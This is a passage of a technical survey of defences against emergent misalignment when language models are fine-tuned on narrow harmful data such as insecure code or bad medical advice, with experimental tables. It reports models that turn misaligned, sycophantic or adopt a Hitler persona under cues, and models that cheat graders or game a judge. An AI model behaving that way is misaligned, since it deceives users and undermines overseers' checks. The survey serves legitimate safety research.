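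A developer could have a judge model label each reply as aligned or misaligned and reward disagreement between those labels, but the judge's scores of everyday replies are test-domain labels. The judge can also score a reply only once it is complete, so the developer would need reinforcement learning to train on the scores.

Another possibility is to fix two answers *a* and *b* to each prompt and compare how strongly each model prefers one to the other:

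*s*(*q*) = P(*a* | *q*) / (P(*a* | *q*) + P(*b* | *q*)).

This is a probability for a choice between two options, so D-BAT's formula applies directly. The developer would have to correct for length, since longer answers have lower probabilities. No one would need to say which answer is better, but the two answers in each pair would have to differ in alignment rather than in topic or style. The original model and the misaligned one could each write one answer per pair.

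Someone must still pick the final model. With two candidates, this may take only one prompt, because a person can easily tell a suggestion to read a novel from a suggestion to take expired medication. That judgment is a test-domain label, though it takes very little effort to get. The main risk is a fault that both candidates share. If both are aligned on ordinary questions but misaligned on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, they will not disagree on those prompts, and neither training for disagreement nor searching for the most informative prompts will reveal the problem.

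### The earlier model as a source of labels

A developer who fine-tunes a chat model starts with a model that already behaves well, which the builder of a cow classifier usually lacks. This earlier model can answer any everyday prompt, and its answers are examples of what "otherwise aligned" means. The two developers with the same insecure code can now get different results, because the one who wants the narrow rule can require the new model to match the earlier one outside code.

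The earlier model can serve in several ways. It can write the aligned answers for interleaving. It can supply token probabilities for a KL penalty, as it did when Soligo and colleagues trained their narrow models. Or it can make the final choice among candidates, if the developer picks the model *P* with the smallest average divergence from the original *P*₀ on a set of everyday prompts,

E_*q*[KL(*P*₀(· | *q*) ‖ *P*(· | *q*))].

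Strictly speaking, this method does use test-domain labels, because the developer trains the model to give the earlier model's answers to test-domain prompts. But no person has to write or judge those answers, so the developer only has to collect prompts.

*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) describes a rough parallel in image classification, where a model that tends to rely on shape and one that tends to rely on texture label unlabelled pictures for each other. If one of them has difficulty learning the shortcut, its labels steer the other away from it, provided that the spurious correlation does not hold in the unlabelled pictures. Unlike the earlier chat model, which has never seen the insecure code, both of these models have seen the biased training data, so one of them has to resist the shortcut by design.

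The earlier model can provide only the good behaviour it already has. Google DeepMind's team traced date confusion and blackmail to fine-tuning data, but they started from a pre-trained model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, so they had no aligned earlier model to copy. Matching the earlier model can also prevent improvements. The model trained on greatest common divisors also got better at remainder problems, and a developer who held its answers to those problems fixed would have prevented that improvement along with the sycophancy.

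The developer must also decide where the narrow task ends. The old model's answer is clearly the right target for a question about marriage and the wrong one for a request to copy a file, but a request for a short story about a programmer is less clear. If the developer collects only prompts unrelated to code, the new model can match the old one on all of them and still misbehave when a question about boredom comes with a few lines of Python.

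## Penalties and regularisers tried on language-model behaviour

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested IRM, V-REx or group DRO directly against emergent misalignment. Researchers have used all three on related problems in language-model safety, and have tried simpler methods on emergent misalignment itself.

| Method | Problem | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | A model refuses a request in one wording but not in another | Safety training |
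| Group DRO | Fine-tuning on harmful data weakens a model's refusals | Before fine-tuning |
| IRMv1 | Fine-tuning restores knowledge that the developer had removed | Before fine-tuning |
| Weight decay, early stopping, KL penalties, interleaving | Emergent misalignment | During fine-tuning |
| Consistency training | Emergent misalignment, sycophancy and other faults | After fine-tuning |

### V-REx across different framings

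A chat model may refuse a harmful request made directly but comply when the same request is part of a role-play. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, treated each framing as an environment. (This Shanghai group is not the OpenAI group that found the persona features.) For every case they wrote several prompts with the same intent. Some were multiple-choice or true/false questions, which a program can mark. Others were open-ended, and a judge model scored these less reliably. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B by reinforcement learning on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, with and without the V-REx penalty on differences in risk.

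The penalty has a flaw that the gradient makes visible. Let *R*₁ be the risk on the easy, reliably marked framing and *R*₂ the risk on the open-ended one. With two environments V-REx minimises

(*R*₁ + *R*₂)/2 + β · (*R*₁ − *R*₂)²/4,

and the gradient of this is

½ · [1 − β(*R*₂ − *R*₁)] · ∇*R*₁ + ½ · [1 + β(*R*₂ − *R*₁)] · ∇*R*₂.

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so it lowers *R*₁ only while the first bracket is positive. Suppose *R*₁ is 0.1 and *R*₂ is 0.6. With β = 1, the first bracket is 0.5, so the pressure to improve on the easy framing is half what it would be without the penalty. With β = 3, it is −0.5, and training pushes the model to do worse on the easy framing. Raising *R*₁ narrows the gap as much as lowering *R*₂ by the same amount, and it is often easier.

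Wang and colleagues propose anchor invariance regularisation, which makes the penalty one-sided. It uses the reliable framing as an anchor and changes the penalty to (*R*₂ − *R*₁)², with the anchor's *R*₁ treated as a constant. The gradient is 2(*R*₂ − *R*₁) · ∇*R*₂, which has no term in ∇*R*₁, so the penalty doesn't directly reward making the anchor worse. If the open-ended answers score better than the anchor, the penalty pushes their score down, on the assumption that the model has probably learned to please the judge.

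The table shows the percentage of cases that each model solved in every framing. The last column uses safety prompts that other models wrote by a different procedure.

| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics | Safety, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 71.15 | 34.31 | 64.60 | 13.73 |
| With V-REx | 35.40 | 7.15 | 60.71 | 8.82 |
| With the one-sided penalty | 84.62 | 59.85 | 63.72 | 60.78 |

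V-REx was meant to increase the number of safety cases that the model handled consistently, but it halved it. The pattern was the same with a second reinforcement-learning algorithm, where the model handled 70.19% of cases consistently with the algorithm alone, 33.20% with V-REx and 98.08% with the one-sided penalty. The main results don't separate the reliable framings from the open-ended ones, so they don't show directly whether the reliable ones got worse. But V-REx did little harm in mathematics, which fits the explanation, because a program can mark the answers to most of the mathematics prompts and the framings differ less in reliability.

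Another test replaced the judge with a crude rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned nearly the full reward, but a proper judge rated its safety poorly. The model trained with the one-sided penalty also earned the reward, but it became safer because the anchors were still graded accurately.

All of this concerns adversarial framing of a model that narrow fine-tuning had not damaged. The contexts were rewordings of a single request, so it made sense to ask for equal risk in all of them. Insecure code and questions about marriage are not rewordings of one request, so that reasoning does not apply to them. The warning about symmetry still applies, and a KL penalty towards the original model avoids the problem because the original model is frozen.

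### Strengthening a model before fine-tuning

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of group DRO. It addresses the case where a company trains a model to be safe and then lets customers fine-tune it on data that may include harmful examples. Models forget some safety examples more easily than others. To find these, Chen, Han and colleagues fine-tuned a safe model on a stand-in dataset with 10% harmful data and noted which prompts it began to answer harmfully. They labelled these prompts "vulnerable" and the rest "invulnerable". They then repeated the safety training with group DRO on the two groups, adding small disturbances to the weights so that the model would learn to tolerate later changes.

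After fine-tuning on four different tasks with 10% harmful data, models trained with the method gave harmful answers to an average of 24.8% of malicious instructions, compared with 34.5% for models given ordinary safety training. Accuracy on the customers' tasks did not fall. On one task, the researchers also tested the method without the groups. The share of harmful answers was 32.9% with ordinary safety training, 26.4% with the method without groups, and 20.0% with the full method, so the grouping accounts for about half of the gain.

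These groups reflect how easily the model forgets an example rather than any spurious feature, and the test measures compliance with malicious requests. Betley et al. found that a model trained to comply with harmful requests behaves quite differently from one trained on insecure code, so a defence against lost refusals might not prevent harmful replies to a user who says they are bored.

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the IRMv1 penalty in a similar way. Unlearning trains a model to lose some piece of knowledge, but later fine-tuning on an unrelated task often brings it back. The paper treats fine-tuning tasks as environments and adds an IRMv1 penalty for them to the unlearning loss. It suggests that a single unrelated dataset, such as school mathematics, may be enough. IRM with one environment is the same as ERM when the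 loss and the penalty are computed on the same data, but here the loss is computed on the knowledge to be removed and the penalty on the other task. The penalty is meant to make the model resist later training, and does not separate core features from spurious ones within that training, as IRM usually aims to do.

### Consistency training

Consistency training addresses the problem more directly. In one common form, a developer takes a clean prompt, adds a wrapper that tends to bring out a bad answer, and trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it does to the clean one, so no one has to write a desired answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the tokens of the answer, while activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal activations.

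Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied these two methods and five others to models in which they had first produced a fault. For emergent misalignment, they used narrow datasets such as risky financial advice; for sycophancy, the greatest-common-divisor data; and for a spurious correlation, the restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" predicts a high score. The table gives the average change in each fault's rate, in percentage points, and, in brackets, the share of the 20 runs that improved.

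| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tests and graders | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

The result is hard to reconcile with the view that emergent misalignment is just another spurious correlation. Methods that reduced it in almost every run had no reliable effect on the restaurant reviews and made the sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani think the outcome depends on how stable a fault is. A sycophantic model tends to agree with everyone, so its answers to clean prompts already contain the fault, and training on them reinforces it. Emergent misalignment is less consistent. The same explanation might apply to the reviews, since a model that relies on "ambiance" presumably does so with or without a wrapper.

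As a simple baseline, training the model on its own most likely answers lowered emergent misalignment in 80% of runs, but by only 0.8 points on average, so retraining on the model's own output explains little of the 17-point drop. But consistency training also raised average compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1 on a separate test, from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The experiment applied the penalty to models that were already misaligned, so it doesn't show whether the same penalty would have prevented the damage during the narrow fine-tuning.

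Other work suggests that consistency training teaches models something rather shallow. Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026). Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The effect was usually large when the hint came before the answer options, as it had in training, and much smaller when it came after them. Gautam, Shah and colleagues found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) that the best method depends on the threat. BCT worked well when an attacker wrote the opening words of the model's answer or filled the prompt with examples of a bad persona. Methods that match internal activity either failed against these attacks or also suppressed harmless behaviour.

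### Persona rates on a line

Most developers already use some regularisation, if only weight decay or a low-rank adapter, and this might stop behaviour learned in one domain from spreading to others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* They fine-tuned five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that showed an unsafe or a sycophantic persona in one domain, then measured how often the persona appeared in that domain and in others, such as cooking or do-it-yourself advice.

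Plotted against each other as ordinary percentages, the two rates would usually trace a curve. The researchers first applied the probit transform, as in the work on accuracy on the line. It converts a rate *p* into the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share *p* of the distribution below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 16% becomes −1. After the transform, the rates lay close to a straight line,

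probit(*p*_out) ≈ *a* + *b* · probit(*p*_in),

where *p*_in is the rate of the persona inside the training domain and *p*_out the rate outside it. Take an invented line with *a* = −1 and *b* = 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 16% of cooking questions. At 84% inside the domain the line predicts 34% outside, and at 97.7% it predicts 58%.

For each pair of domains, one line fitted all five models and a wide range of training settings (*R*² of at least 0.9 in all 14 pairs in the main comparison, where 1 is a perfect fit). Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median *R*² of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. For extreme-sports training and medical questions, OLMo-3-7B had a much flatter line than the other models, with a slope of 0.16 compared with their 0.39 to 0.66.

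Most training choices only move a model along the line. A lower learning rate, for example, reduces unsafe cooking advice mainly by reducing unsafe medical advice too. In Qwen2.5-14B, the line's slope changed by at most 0.13 when adapters of different ranks were used instead of training all the weights, and by at most 0.13 when weight decay varied from 0 to 0.1.

Mukherjee and colleagues mention IRM and group DRO as reasons to have expected more from regularisation, but they tested neither. Results in classification suggest that expectation was too high. A penalty on large weights carries no information about which rule the developer wants. On the waterbird photographs, a strong penalty of this kind helped group DRO but made ordinary training worse.

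Choosing which layers to train did change the slope. Updating only the last three layers gave a flatter line for unsafe advice than updating only the first three, in all ten pairs of domains and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. In Qwen2.5-14B, updating only the last three also gave a flatter line than full training, by a median of 0.28. Because lines with different slopes cross, the flatter line helps only once the model has learned the narrow behaviour well. At that point, the same rate of bad medical advice comes with less bad advice elsewhere.

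The choice of layers made almost no difference to sycophancy. Both lines lay close to *p*_out = *p*_in, so a model that flattered users about legal questions flattered them about as much on sport. The researchers suggest that sycophancy spreads so easily that models behave in other domains much as they do in the training domain.

It is also unclear why late layers help with unsafe advice. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-14B had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no steady trend with depth. Evidently, how easily a persona can be switched on at a given layer is a poor predictor of whether training spreads it there.

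### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein report a much more encouraging result for insecure code. They saved a checkpoint of each model every few steps during fine-tuning and compared it with a counterpart trained on secure code. For every run that ended in emergent misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly worse than its counterpart.

| Model | Run | Last safe step, of 40 | Share of the coding task learned |
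|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the safe versions had learned 93% of the task. OpenAI's service gives no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so the researchers instead cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

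Early stopping requires test-domain labels to choose the step, in addition to the narrow data. To choose it, the researchers had a judge score completions of 240 sentences about subjects such as deception and power, and they also needed a second model trained on secure code. The safe step ranged from 8 to 36. In Qwen3-235B it was 24 in one run and 12 in the other, so reusing the first run's step in the second would have meant stopping too late.

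An early version may also have a problem that ordinary questions don't reveal. Under adversarial prompts, the early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure counterpart, but the early version of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained insecure model.

### Whether the two studies conflict

If the persona line held for insecure code, early stopping could not work this well. Suppose the line has *a* = −2 and *b* = 0.6, and the finished model writes insecure code 99% of the time. The line predicts 27% misaligned answers elsewhere. For a version that has learned 93% of the task, and so writes insecure code 92% of the time, it predicts 12%, which is a worthwhile reduction but far from zero. Part of the gap between this prediction and the reported result may come from the definition of "safe". Finding no significant harm in 720 completions is compatible with a small increase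 in misaligned answers, but hardly with one this large.

Differences in training data probably explain most of the discrepancy. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their unsafe models on medical and extreme-sports advice and tested them on other advice, whereas the 93% figure comes from models trained on insecure code and tested on questions that have little to do with code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, early stopping failed, as one would expect from the line. Misalignment appeared after 38.6% of training on average, and no model could avoid it while keeping 90% of its task performance. So the studies agree where they overlap. Early stopping seems to work when the unwanted behaviour is remote from the task, because the model learns the task before it learns the unwanted behaviour.

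Seven in twelve medical models also became less truthful on a general test. This happened late enough in training for early stopping to prevent it in four of the six cases analysed. Training on code reduced truthfulness in 13 runs. In 11 of them, a checkpoint from before the decline had learned 99% of the task on average, but in the other two the model became less truthful before it had learned much of the task. One of these, Llama-3.1-70B, had made no progress on the task by its last checkpoint before the decline. The order in which a model learns things can differ even between two runs on the same data.

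The studies also used different training data, which may explain why emergent misalignment was more common in some than in others. After fine-tuning on insecure code, only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. All five of Mukherjee's much smaller models spread unsafe advice, and all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned after fine-tuning on medical advice.

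*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that much of its models' apparent recovery from misalignment after only a few good examples came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Superficial properties of the data could similarly mislead a study of when misalignment appears, so any claim about timing calls for caution.

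### Comparing defences by their costs

A defence is easy to design if nothing else matters, since a model that learns nothing from the fine-tuning data stays aligned. Azarbal and colleagues therefore measured both sides. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep the harm within medicine, with the help of about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They compared seven ways to use these examples:

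- mixing them into the training data, with or without extra weight;
- a KL penalty computed on them;
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal activity on them;
- gradient projection, which removes from each training step the part that lies along the gradient of the alignment examples;
- direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers;
- O-LoRA, which trains separate adapters for the task and for alignment and keeps them at right angles;
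- Safe LoRA, which adjusts the adapter using the difference between the chat model and its pre-trained version.

In gradient projection, if *g* is the gradient of the task and *h* that of the alignment examples, the model follows

*g* − (*g* · *h* / ‖*h*‖²) · *h*.

A small step in this direction leaves the loss on the alignment examples unchanged, to a first approximation. Every method traded off learning the task against staying aligned on other prompts, but the plain KL penalty gave a better trade-off than this and the other more sophisticated methods. When the alignment examples were mixed into the training data, the model learned to answer those 300 prompts well but stayed misaligned on others. When the researchers gave the examples enough weight to prevent this, the model learned less of the task.

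Kaczér and colleagues looked for safeguards that a company could apply to every customer's fine-tuning. Besides a KL penalty and interleaving, they tested LDIFS, which penalises changes in internal activity, and two methods that deliberately evoke the bad persona during training. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity, and inoculation prompting adds an instruction to be evil. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages of answers, averaged over insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice.

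| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, narrow domain | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

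A high figure in the middle column means the model learned what it was fine-tuned to do. The KL penalty and preventive steering lower this figure substantially, but interleaving does not.

The selected examples come from a scoring rule. For each candidate answer, the researchers computed the loss under an aligned model, *L*_A, and the average loss under several misaligned models, *L*_M, and ranked the candidates by

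(*L*_M − *L*_A) / (*L*_A + ε),

where ε is a small number that keeps very low losses from dominating. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5, and one with losses of 1.05 and 1.0 about 0.05. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model less coherent, so the researchers removed them. The misaligned models never came from the dataset under test. Models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice could thus pick out examples that protected against insecure code.

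The same safeguards must not hinder customers who fine-tune on harmless data. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on three such tasks. The first is algebra in which the operation symbols have swapped meanings, at the hardest of four levels. The second is answering questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. The third is school mathematics, trained by reinforcement learning on a smaller model.

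| Defence | Swapped symbols | Faroese | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| None | 37.7 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 37.7 | 39.5 | Not reported |
| Preventive steering | 39.2 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 38.4 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 38.2 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 38.5 | 40.3 | Not reported |

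The KL penalty completely prevented the model from learning the swapped symbols, and preventive steering ruined the reinforcement learning. Neither did any harm in the Faroese test, so a safeguard that passes one test on harmless data may still fail another. Except in school mathematics, each figure comes from a single run, and differences of a few points mean little.

The KL penalty was the best method in one study and had significant drawbacks in the other, but the two studies computed it on different text. Azarbal and colleagues applied it to the alignment examples, much as Soligo's group applied it to advice outside medicine, so the model was free to change its medical answers. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning data, where it opposes the changes that the task requires. This version needs no data from outside the task, so a company could use it for any customer, but it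 can't distinguish learning a customer's unusual algebra from a change in the model's character.

Even so, it achieved more than weaker training would have. On the medical data, it reduced misalignment from 51.7% to 35.8% within the domain and from 19.8% to 1.6% on general questions. If the model had only moved back along a persona line with a slope of 1, the rate on general questions would still have been about 10%. Interleaving with selected examples departs further from the line, with 52.4% misalignment within the domain and 1.5% on general questions. Unlike weight decay, these methods use the original model's predictions or written answers to everyday prompts. The written answers are test-domain labels, though the same set can be reused for every customer.

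The studies also differ on whether mixing in good examples works. Kaczér and colleagues found that about 270 random examples cut general misalignment after medical training from 19.8% to 4.4%, but Azarbal and colleagues found that about 300 were not enough. Azarbal's group used a stricter standard, counting every answer that scored below 80 out of 100 as misaligned, while Kaczér's group counted only those below 30. The variety of the examples probably matters as well, since Azarbal's group got better results from a more diverse safety dataset than from their original one, which had only 221 distinct samples.

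How close the examples are to the unwanted behaviour matters too. In the greatest-common-divisor experiment, Azarbal's group tried to prevent sycophancy with examples in which the assistant corrects a user about capital cities. The model still confirmed wrong divisors, and only corrections about divisors prevented this.

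## Breaking the correlation with added training data

Interleaving the fine-tuning data with everyday examples that have aligned answers was one of the best defences Kaczér and colleagues tested, but they evaluated it on ordinary questions. Much of the misalignment returns when a question resembles the fine-tuning data. For a classifier with a known spurious feature, the classic remedy is counterfactual data, such as photographs of cows on sand. The equivalent for a language model is an example that pairs the fine-tuning context with an aligned answer.

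### Misalignment behind a cue

*Conditional misalignment*, by Jan Dubiński, Jan Betley and colleagues, reports that GPT-4o fine-tuned only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% of the time when the prompt evoked coding. The researchers then tried several common remedies and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers with and without a cue in the prompt.

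They first diluted bad data with good data of the same kind. They generated recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% fish recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

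The effect was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. The cue was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which told the model to write its answer as a Python string. Without the cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. With it, the rate was 25.0% for that mixture and 22.3% for one with only 20% insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the rates with the cue were 43.3% and 31.2%. Dilution had removed the misalignment that a standard test measures, but most of the misalignment triggered by the cue remained.

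Further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat worked much better. Afterwards, almost none of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, and 0.41% were misaligned with the coding cue. The original model gave no misaligned answers, so the difference is real but small.

The control model trained on insecure code requested for educational purposes has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on this data stayed aligned on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. An innocent reason for the request therefore does not always keep the bad persona out of the data, so this dataset is a less clean second environment for IRM than it seemed.

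Dubiński's group also studied inoculation prompting by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt describing a malicious, evil assistant. The model mostly behaved well without a system prompt, but harmless system prompts, such as an instruction to be truth-seeking, brought out misalignment.

Another dataset mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models prompted in that format called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of these models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but almost always did when the system prompt contained that instruction. Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the persona. Results varied widely between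 training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wordings triggered the persona.

Two changes made inoculation safer. The first was to train a model on answers it had written itself. With a dataset of deliberately wrong trivia answers, this reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. The second was to include the reasoning that led to each answer. DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate was 18.4% after training on another model's answers without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning.

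### The cell that generic data leave empty

Mai and Kaczér split a prompt into a situation and a request, which explains why dilution fails in this way. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 5,400 examples of bad medical advice and adds 1,080 safety examples. The table sorts all the examples by context and answer, first with generic safety data and then with ContextLift, Mai and Kaczér's proposed method.

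| | Bad answer | Aligned answer, generic data | Aligned answer, ContextLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context from the fine-tuning domain | 5,400 | 0 | 540 |
| Other context | 0 | 1,080 | 540 |

With generic data, the correlation between context and bad answers is 1, as it is with any interleaving. ContextLift lowers it to 0.67 by adding 540 examples to the empty cell, which is medical context with good answers. These examples ask about something other than medicine, so the correlation between medical *requests* and bad answers stays at 1, and only the rule that depends on the request still fits all the training data.

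The method makes these examples from data that the developer already has.

1. Take the opening sentences of each fine-tuning prompt, up to the first sentence that makes a request. A simple text rule recognises requests by question marks and phrases such as "how do I". Keep the passage if it has between 6 and 60 words.
2. Take a set of generic prompts with aligned answers, equal to 10% of the fine-tuning set.
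3. Copy each generic example and attach a lifted passage to the prompt, before the request in 70% of cases and after it in the rest. Leave the answer unchanged.
4. Insert the originals and the copies into the training data, one after every five fine-tuning examples.

In one copy in the security data, a user says they feel overwhelmed by security alerts on a laptop, then asks for the Instagram account of a character from the film *Frozen*. The answer is the ordinary one about Instagram. No one has to write a new answer, mark any example as harmful or name the domain.

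Mai and Kaczér tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with three kinds of bad advice. Each cue was a single sentence about the user's situation, such as that they were changing passwords, and was placed before one of Betley's eight questions. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned. The number before the slash is the result without a cue, and the number after it is the result with one.

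| Bad advice | No defence | Generic examples | ContextLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 36.0 / 63.4 | 1.9 / 18.9 | 1.2 / 2.6 |
| Legal | 37.7 / 69.5 | 2.9 / 41.9 | 1.7 / 6.1 |
| Medical | 34.4 / 75.3 | 5.6 / 58.2 | 6.0 / 12.8 |

With the same number of examples and training steps, ContextLift removed between 78% and 86% of the cued misalignment that remained after training on the generic data. The models still gave bad advice in response to at least 92% of requests from the fine-tuning domain, so they had learned the narrow rule that models fail to learn from ordinary fine-tuning, which is to give bad advice in that domain and not elsewhere.

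When bad advice made up only a tenth of the fine-tuning data, ContextLift still kept cued misalignment at 2.0% to 4.1%, compared with 7.5% to 18.3% for generic data. On the poisonous-fish recipes, a cue about cooking produced misaligned answers 10.0% of the time with generic data and 2.9% with ContextLift. Only 95 of the 600 copies in that test contained a passage from a poisonous recipe, so the method does not depend on finding the harmful examples. On four harmless tasks, including the algebra with swapped symbols and the Faroese questions, accuracy was either higher than with plain fine-tuning or within 1.3 points of it.

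### Testing the explanation

If the fine-tuning context is the spurious feature, the copies should work only if they have a passage from that context attached. Mai and Kaczér tested this by changing only what they attached to the copies. The table shows misalignment after a cue, in per cent.

| Attached to the copies | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
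| A passage from everyday chat | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| A passage from the fine-tuning data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Plain copies did no better than generic data, so repeating the safety examples does not explain the gain. But passages from everyday chat closed 73% to 83% of the gap between plain copies and ContextLift. The simplest spurious-correlation explanation does not predict this, because those passages add no examples of aligned answers in the domain context.

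Perhaps the model learns something more general from the copies, which is to answer the request rather than whatever else the user mentions. The answers that stayed misaligned under ContextLift support this idea. In 74% to 90% of them, the model responded to the cue instead of the question. For instance, when a user mentioned a divorce and then said they were fed up with their husband, it gave bad legal advice about hidden assets. This is close to what it had learned to do in training, applied to a topic the user had raised.

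The domain still matters. With generic safety data, everyday cues produced misaligned answers only 1.1% of the time in the security model and 1.7% in the legal one, so an opening sentence is not a trigger by itself. On either account, the request is the core feature, and the shortcut is to treat the topic of the opening sentence as if it were the request. Mai and Kaczér apply this explanation only to ContextLift's failures, so it is unclear how much of the larger problem with generic data has the same cause.

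The evidence also comes from only one seven-billion-parameter model, trained with adapters, and one judge model. The test cues came from the same domains as the lifted passages, though not from the same sentences. ContextLift can protect only against cues that appear in the fine-tuning prompts, which excludes most system prompts and output formats. The coding cue that worked so well on GPT-4o is among those excluded, and Mai and Kaczér could not test it properly because insecure code hardly misaligned their model. Some datasets contain no opening passages to lift. In a task about classifying contract clauses, the rule found none, so the copies were plain duplicates.

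### Whether ContextLift needs test-domain labels

This method needs extra examples, as interleaving does, but the same pool of examples worked for security, law and medicine. The share of copies also needed little tuning. In preliminary runs on the security data with an earlier set of contexts, shares of 25%, 50% and 75% gave cued misalignment of 2.3%, 1.5% and 1.3%.

The labels for prompts *with* a cue rest on the assumption that the right answer does not change when the situation does. This is obviously true when a question about Instagram is paired with a sentence about a laptop full of security alerts, but it would be false if the lifted sentence mentioned a nut allergy and the request was for a snack. Random pairing rarely produces such conflicts, but a model trained on many irrelevant openings might learn to ignore relevant ones too. The harmless tasks in the experiment did not include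 everyday advice, where this mistake would matter most.

Counterfactual data for classifiers also depend on a person's judgment about which features are irrelevant. For example, someone who pastes a cow onto a beach and keeps the label "cow" has decided that the background should not affect the label.

### Good examples near the problem

Other researchers have found that good examples help most when they are close to the unwanted behaviour. In a test on privacy, Bakman and colleagues trained models on 1,000 examples that recommended sharing or keeping data where that is good practice, as in research. Afterwards, the models gave misaligned answers to 12% to 31% of questions about private data, up from at most 2.4% before training.

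Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 aligned answers about private data returned the misalignment rate to its starting level. Showing the model a few such answers in the prompt also worked well, while a general instruction to pay attention to context had mixed effects. To choose the right examples, a developer must know in advance that data-sharing advice will spread to private data, and there may be many other areas to check.

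One of their experiments requires knowing the test domain but, like the methods based on disagreeing predictors, uses only unlabelled questions from it. They averaged the original model's internal representations of the privacy questions and subtracted a multiple of this average from the representations of the training prompts during fine-tuning. This makes the model's representations of the two kinds of prompt less similar. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings across the three domains they studied. The loss on the training answers still fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 for ordinary fine-tuning.

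A developer who has found some of the harmful examples can delete them or replace the bad answers with correct ones. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared the two approaches. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on equal parts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, with a fixed random selection of the bad examples either deleted or corrected.

| Treatment of the selected examples | A quarter selected | Half selected |
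|---|---|---|
| Delete | 26.8% misaligned | 26.3% misaligned |
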